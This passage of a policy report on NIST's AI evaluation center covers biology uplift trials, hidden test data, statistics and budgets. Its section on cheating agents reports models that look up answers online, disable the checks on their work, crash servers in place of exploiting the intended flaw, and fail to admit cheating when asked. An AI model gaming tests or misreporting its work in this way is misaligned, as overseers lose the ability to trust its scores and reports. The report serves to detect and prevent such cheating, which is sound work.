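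The results also depend on who takes part, and researchers can infer little about trained scientists from a study of novices, or the reverse. Novices are the natural choice for studying whether AI could let an untrained person make a weapon. Trained scientists are harder to recruit, but they start much closer to being able to make one, so a small amount of help could matter more.

Researchers use harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, because a study using the real tasks would teach people to make one. If the harmless tasks leave out a difficult step, such as obtaining restricted materials, even a large improvement on them may make little difference to a real attempt.

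Several other problems can bias the result:

- Participants in the control group may secretly use AI, which makes uplift look smaller.
- Participants know which group they are in, and those without AI may give up sooner.
- People who have had no practice with a model may use it badly, while a determined attacker would have months to learn.
- If the model's safeguards are on, a low result may reflect refusals and not a lack of knowledge.
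- If almost everyone fails, or almost everyone succeeds, the study can't detect much of a difference.

### What a laboratory trial takes

From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the first randomized trial of uplift in a working biology laboratory. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little experience in biology. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus.

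The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a favorable measure afterwards. The trial was also investigator-blinded, which reduced the chance that they would favor one group when judging its work.

The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models often quickly gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

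So few people finished, 4 of 77 in one group and 5 of 76 in the other, that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. An effect at the upper end would mean that AI roughly doubled the completion rate.

A standard calculation shows how large a trial would have to be to detect such an effect reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from p₀ to p₁ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

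n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

participants. With p₀ at 6.6% and p₁ at 13.2%, n is about 320, so the trial would have needed roughly 640 people, about four times as many as it had. Easier tasks would reduce the number, but they would also be less like making a weapon. Researchers can get more information from the same participants by recording how far each one got, and Hong and colleagues also compared success on individual tasks. They found no significant difference there either.

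The models in the trial are also out of date. Even GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as the trial was ending, was far behind the best American models on the Center's ability scale by the spring of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. That scale doesn't measure help in a laboratory, so it can't show how much more uplift the newer models would give, but the trial's result is still weak evidence about any model on sale now. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run a three-month trial and analyzed the data, the models they tested may be a generation old.

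### Why computer-based studies find more uplift

Studies that keep participants at a computer are cheaper and have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, despite the models' safeguards. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used AI.

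The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times, expert virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test, and novices with AI help scored 28%. The latest models scored 55–61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the results come from different studies, but the novices seem to have got only about half of what the models could offer. They may have asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers.

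In a laboratory, a person can follow good written instructions and still contaminate a sample, and may not be able to describe the problem well enough for a model to solve it. This probably explains part of why Hong and colleagues' results differ from the computer-based ones. Neither kind of study can replace the other. The computer-based studies show that models can give novices useful knowledge, but the laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025 this knowledge was not enough to get many of them through the practical work.

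### What other agencies contribute

Most of NIST's published work is on the cheaper kinds of evidence. The Center has published a draft guide to uplift studies, but no laboratory trial of its own. A trial like Active Site's would be a large commitment for the Center, whose budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Biologists and chemists who can design such a trial are also expensive to hire.

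NIST has laboratories and scientists in biology and chemistry, but they normally work on measurement, not weapons. Other agencies have most of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, and the Center can draw on some of it through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The Center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it makes sense for it to write questions based on public science, run them on many models and pass worrying results to agencies with classified knowledge. Those agencies can check whether an answer that looks alarming would work, or whether one that looks harmless contains something an attacker lacks. They can also build tests from secret material in secure rooms. NIST has said little publicly about how the agencies divide this work in practice, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has run a laboratory trial.

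Britain is putting more money into the problem. In 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could pay for many laboratory trials, but up to two-thirds of the money would come from companies whose models the trials would need to test.

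## Hidden test data, cheating models and statistical error

A model's score can be misleading because the developer trained the model on the test questions, because an agent found a shortcut that the testers did not foresee, or because the questions happened to suit the model. NIST hides test data to keep developers from training on it, searches the records of its tests for shortcuts, and uses statistics to estimate the effect of chance. Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for memorized answers or shortcuts.

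### The face recognition tests

NIST hid test data in its face recognition tests long before the Center existed. In the vendor test of 2000, every product worked on the same standard database, so differences in the results came from the software, not the photographs. For the 2006 test, the government supplied both the computer environment and images that no developer had seen, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*.

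Participation in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* is free and open to developers worldwide. Under its rules, a vendor signs an agreement, fits its software to an interface NIST has published, checks that the software runs, and sends NIST an encrypted copy. NIST then runs the software on its own images and publishes the results. The vendor never receives the images, so it can't train on them.

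This arrangement lets NIST reuse the same images many times. To study how accuracy differs between demographic groups, it ran nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST added digital masks to photographs it already had. By the end of November it had published results for 152 algorithms, including 65 submitted since mid-March.

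Most of the tests now run continuously. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* says that in several of them a developer may submit new software once every four months. Participation is voluntary, but vendors keep returning. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a March 2026 update included two new companies and half a dozen returning ones.

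### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory launched a similar program for general AI models, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. An organization can contribute a private dataset and a task to find out how well leading models do on its problem. A developer can submit a model to see how it compares with others on data that none of them has seen.

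Anyone who accepts the rules may apply. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and protects both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive government information that is not secret (NIST's *FAQs*). NIST posts the scores publicly with the names of the organizations that submitted the systems (NIST's *AITE Overview*).

AITE started with three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. The only system on the results page in August 2026 was an open-source model from fall 2025, which NIST called "Example Model 1". The table gives its scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

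| Test | Size | What the model has to do | Score of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 images | Estimate the probability that a measurement shows no dot, one dot or two | Mean squared error of 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 trials | Decide whether all the genetic variants listed for a small region are correct | Average error rate of 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
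| Public safety events | 3,000 trials | Decide whether three video frames show an event such as an emergency | Detection cost of 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and some quantum computers use them. Adjusting them takes expert judgment, which researchers would like to automate. In the AITE test, the model gives three probabilities for each image. The score for one image is

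[(o₁ − l₁)² + (o₂ − l₂)² + (o₃ − l₃)²]/3

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the model's probabilities and l₁, l₂ and l₃ are the correct ones. NIST averages this over all the images.

If an image clearly shows one dot, the correct probabilities are 0, 1 and 0. A model that gives each option one-third, whatever the image, scores (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3, or about 0.22. The example model's 0.27 is worse, but its answers may still have contained some information about the images, because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that always put all its probability on one answer would score about 0.27 if it were right 60% of the time.

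The example model also did poorly on the genome test, scoring 0.56. The score averages two error rates, one for accepting wrong variants and one for rejecting correct ones, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. These two tests leave plenty of room for better models, unlike the high school mathematics tests in the Center's suite.

AITE results provide little evidence of what a model can do elsewhere. NIST warns that people should not expect similar results on new data and tasks. It says some generalization may become possible once AITE has many more tests, and its long-term aim is to have hundreds.

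### Whether the pattern suits models that change every few months

Running a new model on an existing AITE test should be fairly quick because each question needs only a short answer, but making the test takes longer. For the quantum dot test, NIST staff wrote an algorithm to calculate the correct probabilities, and four experts independently inspected all the labeled diagrams, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026).

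A new version of a face recognition product usually does the same job as the old one, so the same test images stay useful for years. A new general model may do things that its predecessor could not, and a test that was hard one year may be too easy the next. NIST plans to add harder tasks to each AITE test as models improve, so experts will have to keep writing them.

Slow testing could also become a problem. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, "as capacity allows", and at first it will accept only a very limited number. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after about two months, so even a short queue could mean that a result is for a model already replaced. But a developer that can resubmit and get a score every week can keep the changes that raise the score, and slowly fit its model to questions the developer has never seen. A limit on resubmission, like the four-month rule in face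 recognition, makes this harder.

Closed models pose the most serious difficulty. A face recognition vendor can send its product to NIST, but the developer of a frontier model is unlikely to hand over its weights. AITE's questions would then have to pass through the developer's servers, which is also a problem for the Center's held-out tests, such as PortBench. AITE is therefore best suited to open-weight models and to smaller models whose developers are willing to provide a copy.

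Hiding the test data also can't stop a developer from training on similar questions. That may be harmless if the model learns the skill, but it can produce a model that handles one format well and fails when the format changes.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can use its tools to get unearned credit on a question it never saw in training. It might search the internet for the answer, for example, or change the program that checks its work. In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman published a study of such cases in the Center's past evaluations.

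The study defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, so that the result no longer measures the intended skill. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model understood it was doing wrong. The Center's *Background* to the study explains that measurement depends on what the tester intended. A score can therefore be meaningless even if the model obeyed every written rule.

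The study distinguishes two forms of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model obtains information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task properly. Hidden questions help against solution contamination because nobody has posted the answers online, but they don't fix a faulty scoring program.

The Center had too many transcripts, or step-by-step records of what agents did, for people to read them all, so it gave each one to three AI models. According to the Center's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the models also received a list of known shortcuts, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that cheating had occurred. The Center counted a transcript as a case of cheating if the average rating was at least 5.

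Staff had developed the system by starting with reviewers that flagged too much, then checking their findings by hand and rewriting unclear instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a good deal, because without it they often flagged legitimate solutions to hacking challenges as shortcuts.

| Benchmark | What happened | Share of transcripts solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Models found answers online | At least 0.3% |
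| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Models found later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Models disabled checks on their work | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Models crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

The true rates could be higher because the reviewers may have missed some cases. The rates are also a poor way to compare benchmarks, since the Center collected the data for other purposes.

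Rates of 0.3% or less are far too small to explain the large gaps the Center has reported between American and Chinese models. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, for example, GPT-5 led V3.1 by more than 33 percentage points on Cybench. The rate on CVE-Bench, about one transcript in 21, is more worrying because it is enough to change the order of two models with similar scores.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between models. If ten models contributed equally to the CVE-Bench transcripts and only one cheated, an overall rate of 4.8% would mean that this model cheated in 48% of its attempts. Its score would be nearly worthless, and models that kept to the intended task would look worse in comparison.

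Other testers had already found similar behavior. METR saw models change the code that scored them, and Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more often. This suggests the problem will grow as models improve, although models probably cheat more on a test with no honest solution than on an ordinary one.

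More recent evidence from Britain supports this. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Not every attempt succeeds, so this result doesn't contradict the Center's low rates. But it suggests that testers will have to watch what models do rather than rely on what they report.

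### Closing the loopholes

The Center first advises other testers to read transcripts, using AI reviewers to pick out suspicious ones and people to check them. It also changed its own tests. Coding evaluations now run entirely offline, and cyber evaluations allow agents to install software and visit only approved websites, according to the Center's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

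These limits on internet access may cause tests to underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker, who would have the internet. The Center found that agents often used the internet for legitimate reasons, such as reading documentation. The Center plans to keep watching what agents try to look up and adjust the limits.

Clearer instructions also help. The old CVE-Bench prompt limited models to the information and files they had received, even though the Center considered it reasonable to download the target program's source code. This put models that followed the rule at a disadvantage to those that ignored it. The new prompt allows models to download the source code, forbids looking up details of the flaw, and states that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. The Center recommends enforcing such rules by discarding attempts that break them or having an AI judge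 mark those attempts as failures.

The study also found that the Center had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, a difference unrelated to cheating by models. The Center learned this only from transcripts those testers had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setting. The Center wants benchmark designers to state what tools an agent should have and what rules apply.

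Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find faults but also reveals the test questions. The Center suggests that testers with private benchmarks could publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest hidden. If they cannot publish even a sample, they could describe their settings and how they checked for cheating.

### How much of a score is chance

Even when the test is hidden and the model doesn't cheat, its score depends partly on luck, because different questions would have produced a different score. In February 2026 the Center and the Information Technology Laboratory published a report on this problem, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes two things that a percentage score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in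 the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

A hypothetical model takes a 50-question test and always solves the same 40 questions and never the other 10. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty, because it would get the same score every time.

Its generalized accuracy is less certain. If the 50 questions are a random sample of all similar questions, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is

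√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057

or about 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. To reduce the standard error to one point, the tester would need 1,600 questions.

Running the same 50 questions again wouldn't help, because this model always gives the same results. Repeat runs would help with a second hypothetical model that has an 80% chance of solving each question. The two models would look alike after one run, but after ten runs a tester could tell them apart and would know much more about the second model than about the first.

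| Standard error, in percentage points | Always solves the same 40 of 50 | Has an 80% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 | 5.7 |
| Benchmark accuracy, average of ten runs | 0 | 1.8 |
| Generalized accuracy, one run | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Generalized accuracy, average of ten runs | 5.7 | 1.8 |

Real models fall somewhere between the two. Their results vary between questions, because some questions are harder, and between attempts at the same question. More questions reduce the error from both sources, but more attempts at each question reduce only the error from the second.

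Many testers report one percentage without saying which accuracy they mean. They often calculate the error with the simple formula above, which gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the test, but the evidence that it is better at that kind of question is weak.

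In the Center's early tests in 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges and the best older model solved 35%, but each score has a standard error of nearly 8 points as an estimate of skill at similar challenges. The Center now uses the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points for a model that solves half of them.

### What a generalized linear mixed model adds

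Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method common in other sciences but used by few AI testers. A simple version builds on the formula the Center uses to rank models, p = σ(θ − δ), where p is the chance that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty δ. The GLMM also treats the difficulties as a random sample from a larger population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates how widely that population is spread. Averaging p over the whole population, instead of over just the questions in the test, gives the generalized accuracy.

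The paper tests this on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. The GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods, but had narrower confidence intervals. A tester can therefore learn more from the same number of questions, which is useful when each question costs money to write or run.

The method also provides information about the test itself. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. This may mean that different questions are hard for models than for people, or that the ratings were poor.

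In another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question but did much better on some questions than on others, somewhat like the invented model that always solves the same 40. They were less consistent on the logic task, so a tester with money for more runs would gain more from repeating the logic questions than the table questions.

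The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. If these assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow, though the method offers some ways to check the assumptions. Both the GLMM and the simple formula also assume that the benchmark fairly represents a larger population of questions, but in practice people choose the questions, often because they are difficult or because they are easy to grade. No confidence interval accounts for memorized answers or undetected cheating.

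### Guidance for tests that NIST cannot run

Most AI evaluations happen outside NIST, in companies, government agencies and private laboratories. On January 30, 2026, the Center published a draft guide for them, NIST AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center invited comments on the draft until March 31. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

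The draft follows the order of an evaluation. Testers should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then choose benchmarks and record whether each one measures the skill directly or by proxy. When they design the test, they should consider whether it treats models comparably, whether it resembles real use and what it costs. Finally, when they analyze the results, they should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers, as Smith reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026).

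DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed budget for agents, the same limit that the Center used for one of its benchmarks in the DeepSeek V4 evaluation. The draft also recommends "canary strings", unusual sequences of characters that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on those files. Failing to reproduce it doesn't rule this out, because a developer could train on copies of the questions without the string.

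A guide like this can influence many more tests than the Center could run. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published advice for outside testers. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on NIST AI 800-2, uses its three principles for designing a test and links to the January draft. The Center's work became part of international advice within six months, though the United States, as a member, presumably helped to write it.

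The network also refined the NIST advice, recommending that testers always score different models' answers in the same way but allowing them to vary prompts and settings to find the best each model can do. This bears on the complaint that the Center's simple scaffold holds some models back, because under the network's standard testers can use either the same setup for every model or a different one for each, as long as they say what the test is for.

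NIST has applied the same strategy elsewhere, including in its November draft on uplift studies. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST published as a draft in August, helps organizations assemble tests for their own AI systems. Common methods also benefit the Center, which can make better use of outside results when it knows how the testers got them.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows it. A company could follow every recommendation in NIST AI 800-2 and still publish only its most flattering results. Guidance also can't give a tester hidden data or early access to a model. But it may matter more when someone else requires good testing. The network's document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a developer that has to show this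 could use NIST's methods.

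## What the budget buys

Congress has given the Center about $10 million a year since 2024. That money has to pay for private test sets, searches for new attacks, reviews of transcripts and guidance for outside testers. Published figures for NIST's spending on AI testing vary widely, mainly because some include a temporary loan and others include all of NIST's AI research.

### The Center's money, year by year

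In fiscal 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, the Center received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set that amount as a maximum. In the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, it set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to $10,000,000" for the Center.

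The Center's one other large source of money has been the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs mostly to help agencies replace old computer systems. In July 2024 the fund awarded the Center $10 million to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, write guidance and do technical research, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Representative Haley Stevens told FedScoop at the time that this "one-time grant" was no substitute for regular funding. She and Representative Jay Obernolte had asked for another $10 million in appropriations but had not received it.

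The Center's award is probably better described as a loan than a grant. In February 2024, GSA began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new award, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). In May 2025, GSA began to favor full repayment. Its announcement of the Center's award did not give the terms, but under the 2024 rule NIST would owe at least $5 million.

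Some sources give the Center's budget as $15 million because they include the loan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on the Center, splits the loan evenly between fiscal 2025 and 2026, adding $5 million to each year's $10 million. The actual payments may not have been split evenly. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in 2025 "for IT modernization", which was probably part of the loan, and no such transfer for 2026.

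For 2027, NIST requested $27 million for the Center, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. The table shows these sums beside NIST's budget for all its AI work.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation for the Center | Loan, if spread evenly | All NIST AI work, including the Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | $5 million | $51 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $5 million | $56 million |
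| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | None | $73 million |

The last column includes programs outside the Center, such as the Information Technology Laboratory's evaluations. NIST's AI work outside the Center comes to about $46 million in both 2026 and the 2027 request. The whole increase would therefore go to the Center, and inflation would slightly reduce what the other programs can buy.

### Where the 2027 money stands

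NIST's 2027 budget request would expand only one activity, the Center's AI testing. The request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by dropping one-time projects that Congress had added. Quantum research would lose 32% of its base funding, and biotechnology would lose 35%.

Congress had not settled NIST's fiscal 2027 budget by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee's Democratic minority said the bill would cut NIST's research funding by $119 million, to $725 million, excluding community projects (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*).

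The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on November 12. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but gives no separate figure for the Center.

The fiscal year began without any regular spending law. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11. It funds the military construction programs described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) largely at 2026 levels. In mid-November, the Senate committee's chair had not said whether or when the committee would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Defense Daily reported that the White House has since sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in the next stopgap.

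The Center is therefore presumably still spending at its 2026 rate. That comes to about $2 million over the ten weeks from October 1 to December 11, compared with $5.3 million under the request. Agencies generally cannot use stopgap money to start new work, so most of the planned hiring probably has to wait.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give the Center a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The authorized amount is $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027.

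Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said at a House hearing in July that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. He had offered an amendment for that amount in committee, but withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly what the Center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. She also offered and withdrew her own amendment on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", according to the House Science Committee.

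### How many people the money pays for

Most of the cost of testing is skilled labor. The Institute for Progress starts from a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs, which gives about $350,000 per technical employee. At that rate,

$10 million / $350,000 ≈ 28 people

$27 million / $350,000 ≈ 77 people

Neither budget would then have anything left for computing or outside contracts. The institute's full method adds 10% for other overhead, and then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing on top of that. The cost per person becomes

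$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

so $10 million pays for about 22 people and $27 million for about 59. Some of them would be managers and support staff. If there is one of these for every six to ten technical employees, as the institute assumes, the smaller budget leaves about 20 people to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, agent security, Chinese models and written guidance.

Under NIST's own plan, only $5.1 million of the extra $16 million would go to pay and benefits. The rest would include $3 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment. The money would create 34 posts, but NIST expects delays in filling them and counts only 25 full-time workers in the first year. At the institute's rate of $350,000 per person, $16 million would pay for about 46 people.

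The list of posts gives some idea of what NIST wants to test. It has five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists, two senior specialists in offensive cyber work and two physical scientists, but no post with "biologist" or "chemist" in its title. The Center would probably keep relying on other agencies for much of its work on biological and chemical weapons. Scientists and engineers on the list would earn about $144,000 or $169,000, which is less than the salaries used in the institute's model, and pay limits may make them hard to hire.

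With the $16 million increase, NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year by 2029 instead of five. That works out to $4 million for each extra report in 2027, but this is too crude to use as the cost of a report because the money would also pay for equipment, research on methods and tests that stay private.

The target of four reports roughly matches the Center's recent output. In calendar 2026 it published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) and GLM-5.3. But a few cyber tests of Kimi K3 count the same toward the target as a nine-benchmark evaluation of V4 Pro, so NIST could meet it with shorter reports.

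About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations, which NIST describes as promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". It is unclear how much of that would pay for tests of political content.

### The estimate of $26 million to $84 million

In May 2026, the Institute for Progress published the most detailed public estimate of what the Center needs. It collected the Center's tasks from the AI Action Plan and Secretary Lutnick's 2025 statement, sorted them into four groups and estimated how many people each group would take. It consulted organizations that evaluate AI and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute.

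The estimate is $26 million a year for a "limited" center and $84 million a year for an "equipped" one. The table shows costs for the equipped version.

| Group of tasks | Annual cost | What the limited center would do | What it would drop or barely do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | Employ a smaller group of researchers | Joint work with the military research agency DARPA; hackathons |
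| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Build basic evaluations and baseline standards | Many secondary tasks |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | Run core tests on new American and foreign models; do basic research on foreign adoption | A wider set of tests, run more often; advice on what intelligence agencies should collect; a center for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks |
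| Share findings and work with industry | $10.2 million | Hold two meetings a year; send a small team to international standards bodies | AI-specific incident response in industry standards; protection of AI companies' intellectual property |

The four groups add up to $52 million. The other $32 million is for leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

The limited center's core tests cover cyber vulnerabilities, Chinese Communist Party propaganda, backdoors, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The institute does not name a whole field of testing that the limited center would drop. The center would mainly run a narrower range of tests and run them less often, which could still be a serious loss when a developer such as Z.ai replaces its best model after two months.

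Neither version assigns many people to tests of general ability, because the institute thinks companies already do these well. Yet the Center's best-known finding so far, that V4 was about eight months behind American models, came from that kind of test.

The administration's $27 million request is close to the limited version, so even if Congress granted it in full, the Center would have only a basic program. The institute points out that NIST prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which were both much better at cyberattacks than earlier models.

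### How well the estimate holds up

The institute is an advocate as well as an analyst. In April 2026 it joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others in signing a letter that urged House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the Center. The evaluation organizations it consulted may also gain from a larger government program. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the institute published a spreadsheet of its costs so that others can change the assumptions.

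The least convincing assumption is that evaluation suites, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". The institute uses it to argue that the Center could hire engineers early to build the tests and later move them to other work. The Center's experience suggests that suites need updating sooner. The mathematics benchmarks in its V4 comparison were already too easy to separate the models, and it changed the suite for GLM-5.2 less than three months later. Its work on agent hijacking also showed that old attacks can miss most of a new model's weaknesses.

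The Center can reuse some parts of a test suite, such as the software that runs the tests and stores the results. A chemistry answer key also stays correct when a better model appears, but the questions can become too easy, and then someone has to write harder ones. The group that builds evaluations and standards is the largest of the four, so if its engineers can never move on to other work, the equipped center will do less for $84 million than the institute expects.

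The computing estimate is also weak, because the institute's method sets it at a fixed share of staff costs, about $5.7 million in the equipped version. The actual bill depends on how many models the Center tests, how often it repeats each test and how long the agents run. As agents take on longer tasks, computing costs could easily grow faster than the payroll.

Other assumptions may make the estimate too high. The institute applies one salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrative staff, though it understates the cost of senior researchers. AI tools could also reduce the labor. The Center already uses models to search transcripts for cheating and uses a program to search for hijacking attacks.

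How much money the Center needs also depends on how many of its tasks it should have. The AI Action Plan only recommends them, and at least one, a hackathon, is not a test. The two groups whose work includes building and running evaluations cost $38.3 million. With the same proportion of support, overhead and computing as in the full estimate, they would cost about $62 million, which still includes some work on standards and intelligence. The $84 million is better read as the price of a long list of duties than as the minimum for credible testing.

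### The British comparison

The British institute's budget is about eight times the Center's, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That makes it around $80 million a year, close to the equipped center's cost of $84 million. Since the two institutes test many of the same models in similar ways, this is decent evidence that $84 million is not extravagant for a national testing body.

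The Institute for Progress says the Center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does. This is hard to reconcile with a British budget of $80 million. The US government would have to spend more than ten times as much overall as the British government, and it spends roughly four times as much. The institute may have used a larger figure for British spending on AI evaluation.

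A testing body's share of the government budget is a poor guide to how much money it needs. Testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London, however much each government spends on pensions or defense. A larger country may have more agencies that want advice, but it doesn't need ten times as many hacking tests.

### Where more money could come from

A larger appropriation is the simplest route, and the only one that would reliably pay permanent staff each year. The administration could also ask for more in its 2028 budget request. The Institute for Progress describes several other routes, each with a drawback.

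**Money from elsewhere in NIST.** NIST's main research account pays for its laboratories, and the institute estimates that leaders can redirect about 70% of it. The account held $1.25 billion in 2026, but Congress had assigned $405 million of that to particular projects. At 70%, leaders could redirect about $590 million of the remainder. Raising the Center's budget from $10 million to $84 million would use about an eighth of that $590 million and take it from laboratories that already face cuts in the 2027 request.

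The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time costs. It could pay for equipment or a new set of tests, but it is a bad way to pay salaries. The Technology Modernization Fund has the same problem and little new money. The House and Senate bills would each give the whole fund $5 million in 2027, half of what it lent the Center.

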